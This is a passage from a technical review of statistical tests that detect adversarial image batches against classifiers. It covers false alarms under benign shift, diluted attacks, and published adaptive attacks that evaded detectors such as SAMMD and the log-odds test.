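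Both statistics detected every PGD batch at the ordinary threshold, with perturbations limited to 4/255. When Zhou and colleagues reset the threshold so that only 1 percent of the CIFAR-10.1 batches raised an alarm, both statistics still detected over 99 percent of the attacked batches. The attack evidently changed the activations far more than the new photographs did.

Resetting the threshold this way requires data from the benign shift, which a defender with only the old reference set doesn't have. A threshold that allows for new photographs also may not allow for snow. This attack was also easy to detect, since VD alone detects it with ten queries. In another experiment with perturbations limited to 2/255, PCD flagged only 17 percent of attacked batches at the 5 percent level, not far above its 7.77 percent for harmless CIFAR-10.1 batches. A stricter threshold would probably leave it almost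 useless against this weaker attack. Zhou and colleagues report the two statistics separately, and the combined test may have a different benign false-alarm rate.

### A batch of cats

Clean images can also set off an alarm just because they come from an unusual mix of classes. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and two clean images have an average similarity of 0.8 if they belong to the same class and 0.2 if they don't. In a large reference set with equal numbers from each class, the average similarity is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Now someone uploads 50 ordinary photographs of cats. Their average similarity is 0.8 to one another and 0.26 to the reference images, so the squared MMD is

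0.26 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.54.

It would be zero for a balanced batch. VD would also respond, with a value of (0.26 − 0.8)² = 0.29, because the cats are less spread out than the reference images.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, avoid this by matching the reference set to the classifier's predictions. If the classifier labels 30 of the queries "cat" and 20 "dog", they draw 30 clean images that it labels "cat" and 20 that it labels "dog", and use these as the reference set in the two-sample test. The match is imperfect even for clean queries. If the classifier mistakes three of the cats for dogs, the reference images drawn to match them will mostly be real dogs.

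Matching requires a larger pool of clean images. To match any batch of 50 with a reference set of the same size, a defender needs at least 50 images for each predicted label. That comes to 500 images for CIFAR-10's 10 classes and 50,000 for ImageNet's 1,000.

Class balance also affects the permutation test. Suppose the queries and the reference set each contain 25 cats and 25 dogs. Only about 16 percent of random shuffles keep this balance, and the others tend to have a larger MMD because the two groups contain different numbers of cats. This raises the threshold, so the test has fewer false alarms than intended but misses more attacks. Shuffling cats only with cats and dogs only with dogs solves the problem.

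More seriously, matching can hide part of an attack. Suppose an attacker alters 50 varied images so that the classifier labels all of them "dog". A sudden run of dogs would be suspicious, but after matching, the reference set also contains only images labelled "dog". The test can then detect the attack only if the altered images have different activations from real dogs. They often do, but the defender has still discarded useful evidence. Counting the predicted labels separately would recover it, but would also set off an alarm whenever someone uploads a lot of cats. The operator would at least know that the class mix had caused the alarm.

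### Related queries

Queries from the right distribution can still cause false alarms if they depend on one another, as video frames, repeated uploads and several crops of one photograph do. Such queries are common and usually harmless.

Suppose a batch of 48 clean queries consists of 12 photographs, each in four nearly identical versions. Its average score varies about as much as the average of 12 independent images, so its standard deviation is about twice what it would be for 48 independent images. The permutation test randomly divides the versions of each photograph between the two groups. This removes most of the extra variation from the shuffled values, so the threshold is too low. With a large reference set, a one-sided test on the average score at a nominal 5 percent level would flag about 21 percent of such batches.

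Gao and colleagues ran two experiments on dependent adversarial images. In one, they used FGSM to attack the classifier's training images, so the adversarial images depended on one another through the classifier. In the other, they ran the Square attack four times on each test image. An MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel rejected the null hypothesis more than 5 percent of the time when both samples came from the same collection of dependent images. The images were adversarial, so these rejections aren't false alarms in the usual sense, but repeated clean images should cause the same problem.

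Gao and colleagues also tried to measure the dependence directly, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero for independent variables. Their estimate was 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ for clean images and rose with the perturbation budget, reaching 2.50 × 10⁻⁵ for the Square images at 20/255. This is weak evidence, because the estimate was lowest when the budget was small, where the four versions of an image are most alike and their dependence should be strongest. The estimate may partly reflect how much the attack spreads the images out.

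To correct the threshold, Gao and colleagues replace the shuffles with a wild bootstrap, which keeps the inputs in order and gives them random weights. The weights follow

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) zₜ,

where each zₜ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and l sets how slowly the weights change. The procedure is:

1. Generate one series of weights for the reference images and another for the queries, and subtract each series' average from it.
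2. Multiply the contribution of each pair of positions i and j to the MMD estimate by the weights for i and j, and average the results.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the fraction of these values that are at least as large as the actual statistic.

If l is 20, neighbouring weights have a correlation of 0.95, and weights 60 places apart have a correlation of 0.05. Related queries that arrive together therefore get similar weights, so the resampled values keep the extra variation that shuffling removes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this brought the rejection rate back to about 5 percent.

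The method assumes that dependence fades quickly with distance in the sequence. This is reasonable for video frames, but not for a shuffled batch or a user who uploads the same photograph once an hour. It also doesn't obviously fit the FGSM experiment, where the images depend on one another through the classifier regardless of their order. The defender must also choose l. If it is too small, the false alarms remain, and if it is too large, the weights barely vary within a batch. The threshold is only approximately correct, and only for large samples, whereas the permutation test is exact for exchangeable data of any size.

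If the defender can recognise the repeated photographs, it is simpler to keep one version of each and run the ordinary permutation test. In the example, this would leave only 12 of the 48 queries.

### Unfamiliar groups and noisy images

Clean data often come in groups, such as images from one camera or records from one hospital, and a guarantee that holds for familiar groups can fail for a new one. Two audits from 2026 measured such failures. Neither involved adversarial examples, so their results are evidence about exchangeability in general and don't show how often an attack detector would fail.

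In their audit of selective classification, Zhou and Wang also tested certified rules on unfamiliar groups. Under these rules, the error rate among accepted inputs should exceed a set limit in at most 10 percent of trials. In a simulation with six groups of data, the error rate under the rules based on the Clopper-Pearson bound and on a betting bound exceeded the limit in at most 1 percent of trials when all six groups appeared in both the calibration and the test data. It exceeded the limit in 9 to 30 percent of trials when Zhou and Wang calibrated the same rules on three groups and tested them on the other three. These percentages count trials with too many errors among the accepted inputs, not trials with too many false alarms.

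The results on real data were mixed. For AI-generated images from unfamiliar generators, the rules exceeded the error budget in 2 to 6 percent of trials, within the permitted 10 percent. For sounds from unfamiliar types of machine, they exceeded even a very loose budget of 40 percent in 18 to 26 percent of trials with three of the four scoring methods.

With one of these scoring methods, nearly all the failures occurred in trials that had valves in the test data. The Clopper-Pearson rule exceeded the budget in 63 percent of those trials and in none of the others. The average failure rate would therefore mislead almost any factory, because the risk depends on whether the factory has valves.

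Thai and Nguyen measured false alarms in the inspection of manufactured products. With four normal reference images per product and a nominal false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the actual rate reached 34 percent on images from the MVTec dataset with added Gaussian noise. This was the highest rate for either dataset under any of the four kinds of corruption tested. On the other dataset, VisA, the rate stayed below the nominal 20 percent under the same conditions.

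JPEG compression resembles an adversarial attack in that it changes fine details throughout an image. Bomatter and colleagues' detector is very sensitive to it. A service that calibrated such a detector on uncompressed images and then started accepting JPEG files could get many false alarms.

One remedy, used by Zhou and Wang, is to compute a threshold for each calibration group and apply the strictest to every input. In the simulation, with an error budget of 10 percent, this reduced the failures of the Clopper-Pearson rule from 27 to 1 percent of trials. But the share of inputs the system accepted fell from 62 to 2 percent, because each group had only 200 calibration points and the hardest group determined the threshold. The method also has no guarantee for groups missing from the calibration data.

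An attack detector could similarly use the highest alarm threshold of any group, but this would lower its detection rate for all the other groups. If the defender knows which camera took each image, giving each camera its own threshold is better, but it requires more calibration data. At about 2,000 clean images per camera for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, ten cameras would need about 20,000. A new camera would need its own set before the detector could be trusted on it.

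### Updating the reference set

If snow sets off the alarm, the defender can add snowy images to the reference set. Some of these images may be adversarial if they come from recent traffic.

Suppose a detector gives every adversarial image a higher score than every clean one. The defender collects 1,000 new calibration images, of which 50 are adversarial, and sets the false-alarm rate to 1 percent. The threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, which belongs to an adversarial image. The detector will catch only about 20 percent of new images from the same attack, although it would have caught all of them with a clean calibration set. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it would still catch about 98 percent. A stricter threshold is easier to contaminate because it depends on fewer images.

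Updating the calibration set with only images that pass the detector still lets in adversarial images that score just below the threshold. It also removes the most unusual clean images, so the threshold falls with every update. If a defender replaces the whole set this way, each time setting the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the actual rate rises to about 10 percent after one update and 26 percent after five, even without an attack.

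Contamination can also begin when a company collects its data. Gao and colleagues describe a competitor who conspires with some of the company's annotators to add adversarial examples to the training data they supply. They suggest using the MMD test to find the reliable annotators, but this works only if the company already has some clean images it can trust.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) proposes a system for OOD detection in which a person checks every flagged input and a random sample of the others. The system uses the answers to update both the scoring function and the threshold. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day would have to pay for at least 50,000 labels a day.

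Their guarantee limits the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts as normal. They call this the false positive rate, but in the terms used here it is the rate of missed detections. The guarantee does not limit how many clean inputs the system flags. It applies only while the distributions of normal and OOD inputs stay the same. After a change, the rate can exceed its limit until the system has collected enough new labels. The set of normal examples stays fixed, so the method adapts to new kinds of OOD input but not to a benign shift in the clean data.

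The proof also requires a lot of labels. At 95 percent confidence, the guarantee starts after roughly 760 labelled OOD inputs if they all come from flagged inputs, and the count restarts whenever the scoring function changes. If a defender used the method for attacks that make up one query in 10,000, collecting 760 of them would take at least 7.6 million queries. Attacks are harder to label than OOD inputs, because a person can see that the classifier has called a cat a dog but usually can't tell whether an attack caused the mistake.

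### Testing whether two distributions are close enough

All of these remedies try to make P and Q equal again for clean data. A defender can instead accept that they differ slightly and test

H₀: d(P, Q) ≤ τ, against H₁: d(P, Q) > τ,

where d is a distance between distributions and τ is the largest difference the defender will tolerate. Statisticians call this closeness testing. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, developed a version for complex data such as images, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

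Their distance, NAMMD, is a rescaled MMD. Let A and B be the average similarities within P and within Q, and C the average similarity between them. For a Gaussian kernel,

NAMMD = (A + B − 2C)/(4 − A − B).

The numerator is the squared MMD. The denominator is smaller when the inputs within each distribution are more alike, which makes the distance larger. Zhou, Peng and colleagues chose this scaling because they found that two distributions with a given MMD were easier to tell apart when the inputs within each were more tightly clustered. The batch of cats has a NAMMD of 0.54/(4 − 0.26 − 0.8), or about 0.18.

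A permutation test can't set the threshold here. Shuffling shows how large the statistic gets when there is no difference at all, but the null hypothesis now allows a difference of up to τ. With m inputs in each sample, the test instead raises an alarm at the 5 percent level if the estimated NAMMD exceeds

τ + 1.645 σ̂/√m,

where σ̂ is an estimate, from the same data, of how much the statistic varies. This controls the false-alarm rate only for large samples of independent inputs, so related queries remain a problem.

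To choose τ, the defender can measure the distance between two datasets whose difference is acceptable, such as summer and winter images on which the classifier works equally well. If no such pair exists, Zhou, Peng and colleagues suggest adding random noise to clean images and measuring the distance at the highest noise level the defender considers negligible. The guarantee assumes τ is known, so the defender needs enough data to estimate it well.

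They tested the method on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes. They sorted the 1,000 classes into ten groups by how much a ResNet-50's confidence differed between the two datasets, and set τ from the fourth group. With samples of 150 images, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 5 percent of the time for the fourth group and those with smaller differences, and more often for those with larger ones. This is encouraging evidence that the test can tolerate a benign shift of a chosen size.

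In an experiment with PGD on CIFAR-10, they set τ to the distance between clean images and images attacked with a budget of 4/255. The test then recognised stronger attacks better than a similar test based on MMD. But a defender would want to set τ from a benign shift, not from an attack. The experiment also used samples of 1,500 images, 30 times the size of the query batches in the CIFAR-10.1 experiment. In the USAD paper, Zhou and colleagues suggest adapting VD and PCD to closeness testing, which might work with smaller batches, but they leave a procedure with a guarantee to future work.

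The number of queries needed to detect an attack depends on how far the attack exceeds the tolerance τ. Zhou, Peng and colleagues prove a bound under which halving this margin quadruples the number of queries needed. An attack within the tolerance will usually escape however many queries the defender collects. Grosse and colleagues found that mirrored digits were farther from clean data, as measured by MMD, than one of their FGSM attacks, so a tolerance high enough to accept the mirrored digits would also accept that attack.

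## How do batch size, attack strength and dilution limit detection?

A test with no tolerance for benign shifts will still miss attacks that are too rare or too weak, even though the attacker does not try to evade it. No test can do well when attacks are very rare, because most batches contain none.

### A limit that applies to every test

Suppose each query is adversarial with probability π, independently of the others, and all other queries come from the clean distribution. A batch of m queries then contains no adversarial inputs with probability (1 − π)ᵐ. Such a batch is statistically identical to a clean one, so a test at level α flags it with probability at most α. Even if the test flags every other batch, its detection rate is at most

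α(1 − π)ᵐ + [1 − (1 − π)ᵐ] ≤ α + mπ.

If one query in 1,000 is adversarial, a test of 50 queries at the 5 percent level therefore has a detection rate of at most 10 percent, whatever its statistic, kernel or layer. (The expression on the left gives 9.6 percent.)

Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, use the general principle behind this limit. The smallest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the missed-detection rate is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions being tested. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to the same event. For a clean batch and a mixed one, it is at most mπ.

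Larger batches raise the limit, to about 65 percent for 1,000 queries at the same π. But to reach it, a test would have to detect a batch with only one adversarial image among 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are scattered at random. If one account sends 50 adversarial images among 50,000 queries from all accounts, a defender who tests each account separately gets one batch that is entirely adversarial. Grouping queries by source can therefore help more than a better test statistic, unless the attacker uses many accounts.

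A video is a natural group of this kind. Zhou and colleagues tested 40-frame clips from 65 videos and detected 81.5 percent of the attacks, with no false alarms. Clips of different scenes would normally differ even without an attack, so the lack of false alarms suggests that the test compared closely matched footage, which a defender would rarely have.

### Measurements on mixed batches

In practice, tests fail long before the theoretical limit. The table gives the share of batches flagged when Zhou and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-10 images with adversarial images generated with PGD. Each batch had 50 queries, the perturbation budget was 4/255 and the classifier was ResNet-18.

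| Adversarial share | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 62% | 99% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34% | 81% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 20% | 27% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

SAMMD raised an alarm about as often on batches with ten adversarial images each as on clean data. This is because, when a fraction π of a batch is adversarial, the batch's mean embedding moves only that fraction of the way from the clean mean to the adversarial one. The squared MMD therefore falls to π² of its full value, which is 4 percent when π is 20 percent.

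Mixing affects the spread differently. If V_P and V_A are the spreads of clean and adversarial activations, the spread of the mixture is

V_Q = (1 − π)V_P + πV_A + π(1 − π)MMD²(P, A).

The last term arises because combining two groups with different centres adds spread. When adversarial activations are already more spread out than clean ones, this term adds to the difference, which helps VD on mixed batches.

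When adversarial examples made up 20 percent of the batch, USAD had a detection rate of 35 percent, compared with 78 percent for VD, although USAD includes VD. PCD, its other statistic, was almost useless at that share, so it mostly added random variation. But if the two statistics provided independent, normally distributed evidence, adding a useless one to VD would lower the detection rate only to about 68 percent.

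Part of the remaining drop may come from the kernel. Zhou and colleagues used a bandwidth more than three times as large for USAD as for VD alone, so the two tests measured spread slightly differently. This is only a guess, because changing the bandwidth made almost no difference in their experiments on fully adversarial batches. A defender worried about diluted attacks could run both VD and USAD, each at the 2.5 percent level. Under the same normal assumption, VD alone would still detect about 69 percent of these batches.

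### More queries help only up to a point

Zhou and colleagues derive a rough rule for how much data a diluted attack requires. Detection is reliable when N·π²·Δ² is large enough, where Δ measures how much clean and adversarial inputs differ in the statistic and

N = nm/(n + m)

is the effective sample size for n reference images and m queries. Halving the adversarial share therefore requires about four times the effective sample size.

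N can never exceed n, however many queries arrive. With 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 queries raises N only from 33 to 91. USAD's detection rates in this setting, with a PGD budget of 8/255, show the effect:

| Adversarial share | 50 queries | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 84% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 27% | 32% | 37% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
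| 1% | none present | 9% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

At a 10 percent share, MMD-DUAL's detection rate rose from 19 to 58 percent, while SAMMD and the other two MMD tests stayed near 5 percent throughout. Small differences in these results mean little. The paper describes 500 tests for each rate, but many of the rates, such as 0.311, are not multiples of 1/500, so the actual number of tests must have been different.

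A larger reference set would probably have helped. With 1,000 reference images and 1,000 queries, N would be 500 instead of 91. By the same rule, to match USAD's performance on a 10 percent share with 50 queries, a 1 percent share would need an N of about 3,300, or about 6,700 images in each sample. A 0.1 percent share would need about 670,000 images in each sample.

### Counting extreme scores

Statistics based on averages are poor at detecting very rare attacks. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed, and 50 of 10,000 queries are adversarial, with scores raised by three standard deviations. The average score rises by 0.015 standard deviations, while chance alone moves it by about 0.01. A test on the average at the 5 percent level would detect this attack only about 44 percent of the time.

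About 13 or 14 clean queries in 10,000, give or take 4, score more than three standard deviations above the clean mean. Under attack the count is about 38, which is very hard to explain by chance.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, analyse a test that does not fix the cut-off in advance. It computes a p-value for each query and looks for the level a at which small p-values are most over-represented:

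HC = max over a of √m · [(share of p-values ≤ a) − a] / √(a(1 − a)).

For large samples of independent normal scores, this test provably succeeds whenever the best possible test would, even when the number of unusual scores and the size of their shift are unknown. The same theory gives the strength a rare signal needs to be detectable. Among 10,000 queries, 50 adversarial scores must each be raised by about 1.2 standard deviations, and 10 by about 2.1. Every method fails below these values, but they are rough guides because the result is asymptotic.

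The theory assumes that the defender knows the distribution of clean scores exactly, but in practice the defender has to estimate it. A cut-off at three standard deviations corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.135 percent, and estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 74,000 clean images. Neither paper tests the method on adversarial examples, but it seems a sensible option for a busy service with a good single-input score.

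### Small perturbations

The next table gives USAD's detection rates for batches of 50 adversarial images at small budgets. Zhou and colleagues used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | AutoAttack | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 30% | 22% | 53% | 81% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 100% | 99% | 85% | 84% | 93% |
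| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 75% | 20% | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 100% | 63% | 98% | 31% | 81% |
| ImageNet, 3/255 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 62% | 93% |

At a budget of 1/255, FGSM was the easiest attack to detect on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on ImageNet. The detection rate for one attack on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another attack or dataset, even at the same budget.

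These experiments kept only adversarial images that fooled the classifier, which complicates the comparison. A single FGSM step of 1/255 probably succeeds mainly on images already close to a class boundary, while AutoAttack can also succeed on more typical images. Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. At 1/255, FGSM images were closer to the boundary than those from the other attacks measured, and their spread differed from that of clean images by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for AutoAttack.

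USAD may therefore have partly detected the selection of images on which the attack succeeded, not just the changes the attack made to them. Testing the unaltered originals of the same images would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test. A real attacker's traffic would also include failed attempts, which could be harder to detect.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues included every altered image in their tests, even those the model still classified correctly. One FGSM attack, with a budget of 0.0001 (about a fortieth of 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4 to 75.2 percent. Their coverage-based detector had an AUROC of 0.71 with 10 images, 0.88 with 50 and 1.00 with 1,000. MMD on the output probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.55 with 1,000. Some other AUROCs for small batches were well below 0.5, probably because each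 came from only 15 random splits.

The number of altered pixels does not reliably show how hard an attack is to detect. VD and USAD detected essentially every batch from an attack that changed just 10 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. Grosse and colleagues could not reliably detect their one-pixel attack on MNIST in a sample of 500 digits, but they compared raw pixels instead of activations.

### Blind spots

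More data doesn't help if an attack leaves the test statistic unchanged. VD compares only spreads, so shifting all the activations by the same amount doesn't change it. Zhou and colleagues prove that USAD's detection rate approaches 100 percent in large samples if the attack changes the spread or the response to noise, but this guarantee doesn't cover attacks that change neither.

A mixed batch can also have the same spread as a clean one by coincidence. Suppose clean activations have a spread of 0.5, adversarial activations have a spread of 0.3, and the squared MMD between them is 0.25. If 20 percent of the queries are adversarial, the formula for the mixture gives

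0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5.

At 20 percent, the tighter clustering of the adversarial images exactly cancels the extra spread from their different centre, so VD would do no better than chance, even with a million queries. It would detect the attack in a batch with a different mix.

A stronger attack can also be harder for a particular statistic to detect. Against FGSM on the vision transformer, VD's detection rate rose from 53 percent at 1/255 to 81 percent at 3/255, then fell to 64 percent at 8/255.

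A test can also miss an attack because of the layer it examines. Each layer computes its activations from earlier ones, so a difference between two distributions can disappear in later layers. If the distributions match at a layer through which all later computation passes, they will also match at every later layer. A test on the second-to-last layer would miss the attack that swaps cats and dogs but gives them normal activations, while a test on an earlier layer might detect it. Pixel tests also miss some attacks that activation tests detect. Testing several layers covers more cases, but the correction for multiple tests makes each test less sensitive.

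### Waiting for a larger batch

A defender who tests small batches gets each result sooner but is more likely to miss the attack. If every query is adversarial and the defender tests separate batches of m, the average number of queries before an alarm is m divided by the detection rate. For SAMMD on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 4/255, the average is 10/0.29 = 34 queries for batches of 10 and 50/0.83 = 60 for batches of 50.

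This makes small batches look better than they are. At a 5 percent level, batches of ten produce a false alarm about once every 200 clean queries, and batches of 50 about once every 1,000. To match the rate for batches of 50, tests on ten queries would have to run at the 1 percent level. If the statistic is roughly normally distributed, SAMMD's detection rate would then drop to about 11 percent. The average wait for a detection would be about 90 queries, so the larger batch would be both faster and more reliable for this test.

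Smaller batches work better when the test is more sensitive or the attack is shorter. USAD detected every batch of ten in the same experiment, so waiting for 50 queries would only give the attacker more time. If the attack has only 20 queries, a batch of 50 is at most 40 percent adversarial. SAMMD detects about 20 percent of such batches, compared with 49 percent when the 20 queries are tested as their own batch. A defender who doesn't know how long an attack will last could test several batch sizes and divide the allowed false-alarm rate among them.

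Early detection also matters because the classifier may act on the queries in a batch before the test is complete. Holding the queries until then prevents this, but it also delays every clean query.

### Finding the adversarial inputs

After an alarm, the operator still has to work out which inputs caused it. Zhou and colleagues show how to divide their statistics into a contribution from each query. For VD, the contribution of query j is

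(V̂(X) − V̂(Y)) · (V̂(X)/m − vⱼ),

where vⱼ is 1 minus the average similarity of query j to the other queries, divided by m. If the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the queries least like the others rank highest. If it is less spread out, the queries most like the others do.

Suppose the reference values are 0, 1 and 2 and the queries are 0, 1, 2 and 7, with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1/16. VD is 0.146. The query 7 contributes half of this (0.073), far more than any other query, but the three ordinary queries contribute the other half because they are far from 7. The contributions are useful for deciding which queries to examine first, but a positive contribution doesn't mean that a query is adversarial. Some query will rank first even in an entirely clean batch. Zhou and colleagues offer no guarantee for individual queries.

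The operator can instead run a single-input detector on the flagged batch. Suppose it catches 90 percent of adversarial images and flags 5 percent of clean ones. In a batch with 10 adversarial images and 40 clean ones, it would flag 9 of the adversarial images and 2 of the clean ones. In unfiltered traffic with one adversarial image per 1,000, it would flag about 55 clean images for each adversarial one it caught. The single-input detector is therefore far more useful after a batch alarm, provided the batch test can detect the attack.

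Grosse and colleagues built their second detector into the classifier by adding an output class for adversarial examples and retraining the network on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial inputs. On MNIST, the network put 99.9 percent of FGSM images with a budget of 0.28 and 84 percent of JSMA images in the new class, while accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2 percent to between 98.0 and 98.8 percent. The network had trained on both attacks, so these results are weak evidence that it would detect unfamiliar ones.

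A test can sometimes detect an attack clearly without showing which inputs belong to it. Donoho and Jin identify a range of conditions in which a test can reliably detect that unusual scores are present, but no method can reliably identify them. The example of 10,000 queries with 50 adversarial images is close to this situation. The count of extreme scores is high enough to reveal the attack, but about 13 of the 38 highest-scoring images are clean, and 25 of the adversarial images are among the thousands with ordinary scores.

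## What do detectors miss when the attacker knows about them?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks designed only to fool the classifier. An adaptive attack is designed to evade the detector as well. An attacker who can compute or closely approximate the detector's statistic can optimise an altered image both to fool the classifier and to keep the statistic below the threshold.

Suppose a detector flags 99.9 percent of the misleading images within the perturbation budget. It will look excellent against an attack that ignores the detector when choosing among these images, but may be useless against one that searches for the remaining 0.1 percent. A detection rate measured on PGD images is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector catches misleading images that PGD doesn't find.

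False-alarm guarantees still hold under an adaptive attack because they depend only on clean queries, but detection rates have no such guarantee. An adaptive evaluation can show that a detector fails, but an unsuccessful attack could mean either that the detector is good or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, write that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences against adversarial examples have held up. They blame evaluations that used weak attacks, which often miss existing adversarial examples, and propose a test for identifying such attacks.

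### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six, including the MMD test on pixels, were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much further an attacker with full knowledge of the detector had to move an image to fool the detector as well as the classifier. The table gives average L2 distances for some of the detectors.

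| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra output class for adversarial examples | 2.26 | Less than 5% higher |
| Separate network that examines the image | 2.31 | Less than 5% higher |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | Not given | 0.227 |
| Dropout score | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Density score | 3.81 | Failed without an adaptive attack |

Only the density and dropout scores required the attacker to make changes that a person might notice, and only on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 3.81 spread evenly over a digit changes each value by about 35/255. On CIFAR-10, evading the dropout score took a distance of 1.1, which comes to about 5/255 per value, and Carlini and Wagner found these images indistinguishable from the originals.

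They still considered dropout the most promising of the ten detection methods. Dropout changes the network at random, so the attacker needs an image that fools many versions of it at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen.

Results on MNIST misled researchers for several reasons. Attacks that change the blank borders around the digits are easy to detect, but an attacker can avoid changing them. The density score works roughly like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does well on handwritten digits but not on photographs. Even without a detector, an attacker has to change an MNIST digit about 12 times as much as a CIFAR-10 image to fool the classifier.

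Another defence looked good because it was compared with a weak baseline. It kept only the 25 most important components of each digit, which made a simple network nearly three times as hard to fool as the same kind of network using all 784. But an undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than almost any of these networks, and more accurate.

Keeping the detector's details secret helped little. In one experiment, the attacker knew the type of defence but had to develop the attack on a copy trained on different data. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time against both the network with the extra output class and an unprotected network, at average distances from the original inputs of 5.3 and 5.1 respectively.

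The dropout experiments also show how easily an evaluation can overstate a detector's robustness. The dropout detector still caught 60 percent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out why the attack was failing, redesigned it, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. A developer who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported in good faith that the detector resists adaptive attacks.

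### The dispute over the log-odds test

In 2019, Roth and colleagues published the log-odds test, which checks whether adding noise to an image makes its class scores drift towards another class. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) replied in *Are Odds Really Odd?* that common attacks produce this drift, but adversarial examples don't need to have it.

They first reproduced the test's good results on CIFAR-10, where it caught nearly every image from an attack not designed to evade it, using a ResNet-56 classifier and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also built a stronger version of the test, a small neural network that checks the class scores with and without noise for any anomaly. Then they tried two adaptive attacks, their own and one that Roth and colleagues had suggested. The table gives detection rates at a 5 percent false-alarm rate for one of the four noise levels they tried.

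| Detector | Attack that ignores the detector | Adaptive attack suggested by Roth and colleagues | Adaptive attack by Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Neural network on the same scores | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

Both adaptive attacks fooled the classifier more than 99 percent of the time. With the largest amount of noise, the log-odds test still caught 88 percent of images from the suggested attack but none from the new one. An evaluation using only the suggested attack would therefore have made the test look fairly effective.

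The obvious response is to retrain the detector on the new images. When Hosseini and colleagues did this, detection rose to 62.7 percent, but it fell to 1.7 percent when they attacked the retrained detector. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9 percent. They conclude that class scores cannot reveal adversarial examples. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one dataset, but nothing in their results suggests that more retraining would have helped.

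A detection rate of 2 percent at a 5 percent false-alarm rate means that the adversarial images set off fewer alarms than clean ones. A defender could therefore treat a batch of 100 queries with no alarms as suspicious, because 100 independent clean images have only a 0.6 percent chance of setting off none. An attacker who knew about this check could make a few images look slightly odd, but would then have to control the whole distribution of scores rather than just keep each score low.

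### An adaptive attack on batch tests

An attacker can evade SAMMD, even though this means controlling a whole distribution, which sounds much harder than fooling a detector one image at a time. Gao and colleagues reported that SAMMD withstood the adaptive attack they designed for it, but Kaya and colleagues later showed that a better attack could evade it.

The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The statistical test SAMMD detected three ordinary attacks in every trial, using 30 images for PGD and 40 and 50 for the other two. An adaptive attack then targeted the classifier's second-to-last layer, which SAMMD examines. SAMMD raised an alarm in only 1 percent of those trials, even with 100 images, and nearly all the images still fooled the classifier.

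Simple MMD tests on the activations of earlier layers, up to about the 14th of 17, still detected 80 to 100 percent of the same batches. When Kaya and colleagues attacked the 5th layer instead, the detection rate there fell to 3 percent, but a test on the 14th layer still detected every batch. Evading the test on one layer sometimes helped evade the test on another with similar features, such as the 8th and the 11th, but this did not extend across the whole network.

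Testing every layer gives little protection against an attack on all the layers together. When Kaya and colleagues ran such an attack, the detection rate with 100 images fell to between 0 and 3 percent at each layer. SAMMD's detection rate was below 1 percent, and 97 percent of the images fooled the classifier. In their main experiments, combining the p-values from all the layers did no better than using the best single layer.

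The result held for three network architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Between 94 and 100 percent of the images fooled the classifier. With 300 images per test, the test on the best layer detected at most 9 percent of batches. SAMMD detected at most 6 percent, except on one CIFAR-10 network, where it detected 28 percent. A classifier two-sample test, which uses a different statistic and which the attack did not target, also detected at most 6 percent.

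### What evasion costs the attacker

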